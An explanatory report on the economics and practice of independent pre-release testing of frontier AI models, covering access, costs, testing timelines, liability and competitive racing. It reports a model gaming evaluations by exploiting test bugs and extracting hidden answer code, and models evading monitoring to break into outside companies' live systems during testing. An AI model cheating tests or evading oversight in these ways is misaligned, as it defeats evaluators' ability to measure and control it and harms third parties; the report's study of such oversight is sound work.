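# Incentives for independent testing of AI systems before release, and the role of self-regulation

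## What independent testing before release involves and what it costs

Independent testing of an AI system is assessment by an organisation other than its developer. It is called pre-release, or pre-deployment, testing if it happens before outside users have access to the system, although the developer's staff may already be using it. The practice centres on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Testers try to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it could escape human control, and how well the developer's safeguards work.

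Most of this testing is voluntary. The developer chooses whether to invite a tester, what to show them and for how long, and then decides whether to release the system. It bears the cost and delay immediately, while much of the harm that testing might prevent would come later and fall on other people. Proposals to address this mismatch fall into four groups. Self-regulation leaves companies to write and enforce their own rules. Voluntary certification gives a company some legal or commercial reward when an outside body states that it meets a standard. Liability, usually combined with insurance, makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The fourth group would require testing by law. How well any of these could work depends partly on what a test involves and who can afford one.

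### Who tests

A developer's own staff test its models throughout development. They know the models best, but they work for the company that wants to sell them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, treats outside assessment as an addition to this internal work that can bring independent methods.

Some outside testers are contractors, such as EquiStamp, which builds and runs evaluations as a business. Others are independent research organisations. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent here is a model that software allows to act on a computer over many steps. METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts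 of free tokens from them. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, has tested Anthropic's models for deceptive behaviour, among other things.

Governments also test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built one of the world's largest evaluation teams since late 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). State institutes can use secret information about weapons and hostile actors, which no private tester has.

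### The steps of a test

Every outside test begins with an agreement on access. Most testers get black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, but cannot look inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two deeper kinds. Grey-box access also lets testers see some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine all of the model's internal workings.

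In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, using OpenAI's API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model). OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version with safeguards removed, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers), a set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. The version without safeguards matters because when a model refuses a request, testers can't see whether it could have carried it out. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, lists such a version among the things a tester needs, along with the right to train the model further and regular talks with the developer's own evaluators. The institute also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the test questions,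 since a developer that knows the questions can train on them.

Testers also have to keep information secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. UK AISI gives each company and each exercise its own codename.

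Testers write their tasks before the model arrives, because the testing window is too short to write them afterwards. UK AISI also drafts its report of the results in advance, a practice it calls preregistration. Testers base the tasks on a risk model, which sets out how a capability could lead to a harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts have to imitate one. Each set of tasks also needs a baseline, which is the score that human experts, novices or earlier models get on it. Question sets with automatic grading are the cheapest method. Agent tasks cost more, because the tester has to build a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, costs even more. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, internet search.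 These studies take so long that no institute can run them for every danger.

The tester then runs the model. In its first year, UK AISI sorted this work into tiers. Light automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A worrying result led to a standard tier with manual work, which took another week or two. A large jump in capability led to full expert red-teaming over several weeks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used its own suite of software tasks, from which it calculates a "time horizon". This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

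METR had the most trouble with grading. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden shortcuts, more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

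OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood informally that the team was checking for confidential material, and the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In the last step, the developer weighs outside findings together with its own. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and test results) that the testing had informed its decision to release the model under its own "AI Safety Level 3" precautions. UK AISI thought the science was too young for any outside test to certify a system as safe. Still, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which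 UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

### The running costs

The fullest public accounts of what it costs to test a model come from researchers who publish their bills. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in fields such as coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The models ranged from cheap ones like Gemini 2.0 Flash to the strongest at the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The comparison cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, so the average cost per attempt was a little under $2.

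Costs vary widely around the average. Running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens allowed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median for one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On one web-navigation benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 solved 40% of the tasks, while another that cost $171 solved 42%. Safety testers want to know the most that a model can do, so they may have to pay to test several configurations without knowing beforehand which will do best.

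These prices all cover a single attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when researchers required success on all eight attempts. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Safety testers also need repeated attempts because even a one-in-eight success rate at a dangerous task is an important finding, and a tester who tries the task once has a seven-in-eight chance of missing it.

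In a static benchmark, an older kind of test, a model answers a fixed set of questions. Differences between models tend to show up on a small share of them, so researchers can drop most of the questions and still rank the models in nearly the same order, using a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the computation. One team cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent tests shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long chain of actions that is expensive to run, and chance affects the results enough to make a small sample noisy. The method that achieves this saving keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. It works for ranking agents but is less useful for safety testing, because it discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, and a new danger would appear there first.

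Hard tasks also use the most tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one larger exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. At Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million input tokens, one attempt at that exercise would cost at least $450, before any discount for repeated text. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Testers who can't afford large token budgets will therefore tend to report that a model is safer than it is.

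Some test material has to be bought. Chris Canal, the chief executive of EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that his company had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find serious software flaws that nobody has published. To do that responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten of them would cost more than the whole leaderboard with eight repeats. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would save the money but mean running the test on other people's systems.

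Staff are the other large cost. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI labs. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. It is only a rough guide to the cost of testing, because AVERI is a think tank and does not sell audits. At that rate, five people working for three weeks would cost about $134,000.

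Prices for a whole outside assessment are scarce, partly because some testers do not charge. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. The nearest figure for 2026 comes from an investigation after an incident. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and the research group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Over six days they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). They spent much of that on having an OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The figure excludes salaries, and a pre-release test has a different purpose, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

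These sums are small for a frontier developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, and $400,000 is less than 1% of that. The costs are heavy for outside testers. Running one agent once on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce published research papers, costs about $9,500, and a publishable comparison of six models with three repeats costs more than $150,000. Free credits close the gap for testers to whom developers choose to give them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects, counts such credits as only partial control over the means of testing, because the provider can withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data or model access reached partial independence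 at most.

### What the developer stands to lose

A developer could easily afford all the costs described in the previous paragraphs. Its reasons for hesitating are different and harder to quantify.

Longer tests need staff to supervise them and may delay the release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also point out that a model can change substantially in the last month before release, so a tester who starts early may assess a different model from the one released. The same problem affects an approach UK AISI has considered for gaining time, doing most of the testing on a "proxy", a model that is available earlier and resembles the one due for release. How to define that resemblance precisely remains an open scientific question.

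Testing can also expose a developer's secrets. A tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can work out details of its size and design. People who test for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. The risk grows with the depth of access, and it is greatest in what Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call an embedded assessment. Outside evaluators then work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and they may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the test. Other industries limit such risks. Nuclear sites escort their visitors, and in the United States certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar wait could keep evaluators from going straight to a developer's competitor. Charnock, Williams and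 colleagues observe that with strong enough limits of this kind, an evaluator could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

No such arrangement removes the risk of an unwelcome finding, because the purpose of testing is to produce findings. An evaluator might discover that a monitoring system the company has already publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity. The finding may also reach a court. In the United States, a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report that it had commissioned on a data breach. Developers can ask for redactions, a right of reply, or even a clause that lets them withdraw before publication, though each makes the result less useful to everyone else.

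Charnock, Williams and colleagues nonetheless judge that the benefits of embedded assessment, including savings to the developer, substantially outweigh the risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that it had "temporarily slowed model development" and suffered "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment that found the weakness first would have cost much less. But one incident does not show how often an assessment would find such a weakness in time, which a developer needs to know to decide how much to spend on looking. That decision also depends on who would bear the harm.

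### Days where there were weeks

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The public record only partly supports this. The fullest list of testing times is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed. Miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the entries.

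| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | under 1 week |
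| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testers commonly had only about a week already in 2024 and early 2025. METR's time with OpenAI's models then lengthened before it shortened again, while UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days. The entries cover different testers and kinds of work, so they cannot establish an industry-wide trend. Testing periods have nonetheless fallen short of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, with access four weeks before release and three weeks of work.

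Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that in one to three weeks testers can try standard prompts and existing benchmarks, but often find only the obvious weaknesses. Testers usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat a test that failed. By UK AISI's early estimate, even a light automated test took one to two weeks from start to finish, so three working days give testers enough time to run one but hardly any to check it. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. It decided that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

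Limits on access further reduce what testers can do in the time they have. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection and a cap on requests with other testers, so they reach the cap before they have tested everything they want to. However, one developer reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) survey that it had given an outside evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access, with a cap higher than the one for paying customers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes both the short testing periods and the tight caps to the voluntary nature of access, which means testers need to stay on good terms with the companies.

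### Whether release is the right moment

More time before release would not prevent harm that happens earlier, as METR argued in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A capable agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control during training or while the developer's own staff are using it. METR wanted AI developers to take precautions long before release, as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens do long before anything leaves the building.

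At the time, the danger was mostly hypothetical. Later, in the Hugging Face break-in, the models harmed an outside company during a safety test. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' live systems during tests, and in August 2026 news reports described a similar incident at Meta. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, concluded that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

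The weaknesses that mattered in these cases were in the developers' containment and monitoring, which an outsider cannot see by questioning a model through an API. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents of misbehaviour, and in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would also notice something worse. METR added that a conventional pre-release test could not establish whether models were learning to evade the monitoring. A month later, OpenAI's models, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, evaded it and got into Hugging Face.

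Testers have begun to try schedules that aren't tied to releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026, whether or not a release was near. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities, including one that METR thought would be hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose running such assessments continuously, with public reports at least every quarter.

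Testing before release is still useful against misuse by the public, who usually cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. Testing earlier does not remove the danger of the test itself. Chan told Axios that earlier tests, tighter containment and closer monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders. Few organisations are qualified to carry out embedded assessments, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect that these organisations may have to take staff from pre-release testing to do them.

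## Why the developer pays for a test and others gain from it

A simple inequality describes a developer's decision about an outside test. The developer gains from the test if

p × H × s ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > C + D

On the left, p is the chance that the test prevents a harm, H is the size of the harm in money, and s is the share the developer would have borne through damages, lost customers or disruption to its own work. The harm would come t years from now, and r is the yearly rate at which the developer discounts future money. On the right, C is the price of the test and D is what the developer loses by waiting for it.

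For society as a whole, s is 1, because every dollar of the harm falls on someone. The part the developer does not bear is an externality, a cost that a company's activity imposes on others.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a test has a 1% chance of averting a $10 billion harm five years from now, and the developer would bear 5% of that harm. The test costs $0.5 million, and the delay it causes costs $20 million. These figures are invented, though the test's cost is close to the $400,000 in computing that the Hugging Face investigation used.

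On average, the test averts $100 million of harm, of which the developer would bear 5%, or $5 million. At a discount rate of 15% a year, $5 million in five years is worth about $2.5 million today. The developer would have to give up $20.5 million to run the test, so it declines. The full $100 million benefit to society is worth about $86 million today at 3%, a rate of the kind governments use for public projects. The developer would test only if it bore at least about 41% of the harm.

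| Version of the example | Test's value to the developer, before costs | Share of the harm at which it would test |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.5 million | 41% |
| Developer discounts at 3% | $4.3 million | 24% |
| Harm comes at once | $5 million | 21% |
| Waiting costs nothing | $2.5 million | 1% |

The cost of waiting deters the developer far more than the price of the test does. If waiting cost nothing, a developer with a 5% share would pay for the test. With the original figures, it would want a test with at least an 8.2% chance of averting the disaster, while society gains from any test with a chance above 0.24%. The developer therefore has no financial reason to run a test that falls between those two figures, even though the test is worth doing.

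The example simplifies by treating the loss from waiting as the same for everyone. Users who get a useful model some weeks late lose something that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. But any sale the developer loses to a rival during those weeks is a gain for the rival.

The 1% could be the product of a 4% chance that the model would cause the disaster, a 50% chance that the tester finds the cause, and a 50% chance that the developer then fixes it or holds the model back. On the last step, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Limiting the test to three working days lowers p, as does refusing to move the launch date.

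A company that may run out of money this year has a high discount rate, because it has little reason to care about damages it might owe in five years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes many frontier developers as start-ups that operate at enormous losses, and suggests that their managers put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. But impatience is only part of the problem, since the table shows that a developer as patient as a government would still have to bear 24% of the harm.

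### What lowers the developer's share

Liability law is meant to make whoever causes a harm pay for it, which would bring s up to 1. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed why it often falls short. In his model a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If h is the harm an accident would do, the best choice for society minimises x + p(x) × h. A company that has only the courts to fear instead minimises

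x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller. The company takes the right amount of care only if a suit is certain and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise it behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. A company with $2 billion in assets and a one-in-four chance of a suit over a $10 billion harm would expect to pay $500 million, which is one way to arrive at the 5% in the example.

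Shavell gives two reasons why victims may never sue. They may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be spread across so many people that no one loses enough to justify a suit. He had pollution and health risks in mind, but both reasons also apply to AI. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used a model, let alone which developer's. And if a $10 billion loss fell equally on 20 million people, each would lose $500, much less than a lawsuit costs. A class action, in which many victims sue together, helps only if they know whom to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, add a third reason, legal time limits, which matter most for harms that take years to appear.

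The other limit is the company's assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant it should not and then spend too little on safety. In Shavell's model, a company with low enough assets takes no care at all under strict liability (liability for harm however much care the company took). Such a company also has less reason to insure. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses he would never have had to pay.

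A company as large as Google could easily pay $10 billion, so the limit on what it can pay would matter only in a much bigger disaster. A start-up that is losing money could reach its limit in a much smaller one.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that limited assets and a low chance of a suit affect care differently, although earlier writers had treated them alike. A company that sometimes escapes a suit bears a fixed proportion of any harm, while a company with limited assets bears everything up to a cap and nothing above it. This matters for safeguards that make a disaster smaller, such as quick detection or an emergency shutdown. Suppose that a safeguard would cut a $50 billion disaster to $20 billion. A very rich developer with a one-in-ten chance of a suit would expect to save $3 billion in damages. A developer that was certain to face a suit but had only $10 billion would save nothing,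 so it has no financial reason to pay someone to check that the safeguard works. (The cap can also work the other way. A company near insolvency may spend too much on care, since some of the money would otherwise have gone to its victims.)

The developer's incentive to test also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell found that limited assets weaken incentives less under this rule than under strict liability. Reasonable care removes the company's liability altogether under negligence, but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. Suppose courts regarded an outside test as part of reasonable care. In the example, the model has a 4% chance of causing the disaster without the test and a 3% chance with it. Under strict liability, the test lowers the developer's chance of being liable by one percentage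 point. Under negligence, it lowers that chance by all four points, so the prospect of paying about 10% of the harm would be enough to make the developer test, down from 41%.

But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent company can defend itself by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, three in four disasters would have happened even if the developer had run the test. If a court could tell which ones, a developer that skipped the test would pay only for the remaining quarter, and the necessary share would go back up to 41%.

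Shavell concluded that when lawsuits are unlikely enough, or a company's assets are small enough, a uniform safety rule reduces risk better than liability alone. This holds even though the regulator in his model knows less than the companies do about the danger each poses.

### Rivals who release first

Nearly all of the cost in the example comes from waiting, and that cost depends heavily on what other developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

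In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all held back. The signatories see this pressure at first hand, but their petition does not measure it.

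Gan (2026) estimates its size with a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, and each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies. One company wins a commercial prize, and each company improves its chance of winning by finishing earlier.

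Gan then calculates how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the industry for a company to accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Companies that set a common pace would accept the month if it cut the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A company racing on its own would want a cut of about 8.3 points. Only 0.25 points of that come from discounting, because the companies discount at just 3% a year. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only its own third of the hazard, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

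By the same formula, if one of three evenly matched companies waited a month, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 31.7%. If the prize were worth $10 billion, the month would cost that company about $165 million, or eight times the cost of delay in the example. Its two rivals together would gain as much as it lost. If all three companies waited a month, their odds would stay the same.

Holding back alone also does less for safety than a rule that binds every company. When one of the three companies in the model slows to the pace that would suit all three, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three would lower it to 6%.

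These numbers depend on untested assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5 points are therefore what competition would have to contribute if those assumptions were right. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing company would accept the month for a cut of 1.7 points, which is still about seven times what companies acting together would want.

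The model does not include outside tests, but Gan applies it to the September 2026 accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI companies signed with President Trump. The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator and sets no limit on speed. To represent a greater effort on safety, Gan raises every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In the model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies also race harder. This suggests that tests can make a race less dangerous even if they don't reduce the reward for winning it.

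### Findings that rivals can use

A test of one model may also protect people who use other models. The tester may discover a way around a common type of safeguard, or a fix that works on any model. Suppose that four rivals' models have the same flaw as the model in the example, and that each rival would act on the finding if told about it. The test would then be worth about $431 million to society instead of $86 million, but still $2.5 million to the developer that pays for it.

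Sharing the finding may even leave that developer worse off, because its rivals can fix the flaw without paying or waiting for a test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this free-riding. Each developer benefits when others invest in safety and would rather let them pay.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, analyse a similar problem among companies that use AI agents and must decide how much of the agents' work to check. Each company pays for its own checking, but the checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other companies can use. A company keeps adding checks until

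cost of one more unit of checking = ϑ × benefit of that unit to society

where ϑ (theta) is the fraction of the social cost of failures that the company bears. Society would set ϑ at 1. Each extra unit of checking costs more than the last, so a company with any lower ϑ stops too early. In other words, companies check too little whenever liability is partial, and as ϑ approaches zero they stop checking altogether. If the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to the amount of checking, and every unit is worth the same to society, a company that bears 5% of the harm does 5% of the checking it should.

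Full liability in the ordinary sense would not quite bring ϑ up to 1, because it makes a company pay for its own failures but not for failures elsewhere that its knowledge could have prevented. To correct that, someone would have to pay companies to share their findings, or require them to.

### Slow feedback

Catalini and colleagues also explain why companies tend to neglect harms that are slow to appear. In their model, the cost of checking a piece of work is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code does not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. The wait adds to the cost because whoever approved the work is responsible for any hidden error until it appears. Hiring better experts may not help, since their higher wages can outweigh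 the time they save.

Each company has a budget for checking, and it lets the agent do a task unchecked if checking would exceed that budget. The less liability a company faces, the smaller the budget it chooses. Companies therefore spend the least on checking for slow and diffuse harms, which cost the most to check for. In the inequality, delay reduces the value of a test through discounting. It can also reduce s, because by the time the harm appears, the evidence may be gone, the legal time limit may have passed, or the company may have closed.

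The argument about partial liability applies unchanged to tests of models, since it requires only that more testing costs more and that the developer bears part of the harm. The argument about slow feedback applies less well, because a tester can build a task with a known answer and find out within hours whether a model can break into a particular system. It may still take years to learn whether that ability leads to real attacks, and how much damage they do.

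A developer can test a model once and release it to everyone, while a company that checks agents' work has to pay again for each new piece of work. If people used the model in the example a billion times, the $20.5 million would come to about two cents per use. If a harmful model is released, the damage can grow with each use, so testing before release is good value for society.

Developers can also save money by having one AI model check another, as the Hugging Face investigators did with their records. Catalini and colleagues warn that models with similar designs tend to miss the same errors. Such a test has a lower C but may also have a lower p.

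Their result comes from a theoretical model, and they do not estimate ϑ for any real company. It shows the direction of a partial share's effect, but not how far frontier developers fall short.

### Forces that favour testing

Some harms reach the developer quickly, as when the Hugging Face break-in held up OpenAI's own research. For such losses, s is high and t is close to zero. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of preventing a $200 million interruption to the developer's own research within the next few months. The test is worth nearly $40 million to the developer, so it would pay the $20.5 million even if it cared about nobody else. Developers therefore have good reason to look for flaws that would disrupt their own work, but this reason doesn't apply to flaws that would hurt only outsiders, years later.

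Reputation can raise s without a lawsuit, because customers and staff may leave as soon as they hear about an accident. But they have to know whose model was responsible, so reputation is a weak incentive to prevent many of the harms that also escape the courts. Concern for reputation can also discourage testing if the developer expects to have to publish whatever the tester finds.

Investors can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to test. Brundage and colleagues list them among the people who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. If investors charged an untested company more for capital, they would raise s, and patient investors would let a company use a lower r. But investors also reward growth. Karpf (2026) describes an outright race among AI companies for market share and investors' money in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and calls it "a recipe for the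 worst possible outcomes". This pressure raises D.

People who own shares across the whole market would bear more of the harm from an AI disaster than the developer would, because they would lose money on the other companies it hit. But Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so they would also lose money if a slowdown left those expectations unmet.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If customers preferred tested models, a developer would gain sales from a test and D could become negative. But Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough unless developers also slow down. Karpf agrees about the race to the bottom, and adds that Anthropic was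 then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Business customers have the clearest reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a developer that supplies a model to several competing companies, which bear the cost of the model's accidents. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

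Part of this demand reaches the developer through the fees the agencies pay. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it, and s rises even if the developer suffers no direct loss from accidents. t is also short because the fees arrive soon after the sale. But the developer has to invest in safety before it negotiates the fees, and the agencies keep some of the savings. If a safer model saved them $40 million and the developer could get half of that, it would spend at most $20 million on making the model safer. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole.

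The agencies in his model can also see how safe the AI model is before they agree on a fee. Real buyers often cannot, so a developer has a reason to pay for independent tests that would prove its model is safe. Without such evidence, cheap unchecked products tend to drive out carefully made ones, as Catalini and colleagues argue about agents' work.

Tsoy limits his analysis to everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, where customers' demand for safety is much weaker. A bank that buys a coding assistant will pay to avoid faulty code, because it would bear the cost. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Choosing a more careful developer would barely reduce the bank's exposure to that weapon, since the stranger could use a less careful developer's model. Sometimes the customer harms people who have no part in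 the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the people they show.

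## The case for self-regulation

Companies can regulate themselves individually or as an industry. Self-regulation can include outside testing if the companies choose the testers and agree to the terms. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies adopted this approach for frontier models. Supporters think legally requiring outside tests would do more harm than good, and their reasons have changed little since 2023.

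### What companies and trade groups argue

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of the report that followed, records the answers of several business groups. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to let companies assess themselves and opposed uniform requirements for outside assessments. The Developers Alliance, which represents software developers, wrote that accountability measures "should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed".

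One reason to leave assessment to developers is that they know best how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and how their staff use it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Trump making a similar point in September 2026. He said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because the models are so complex.

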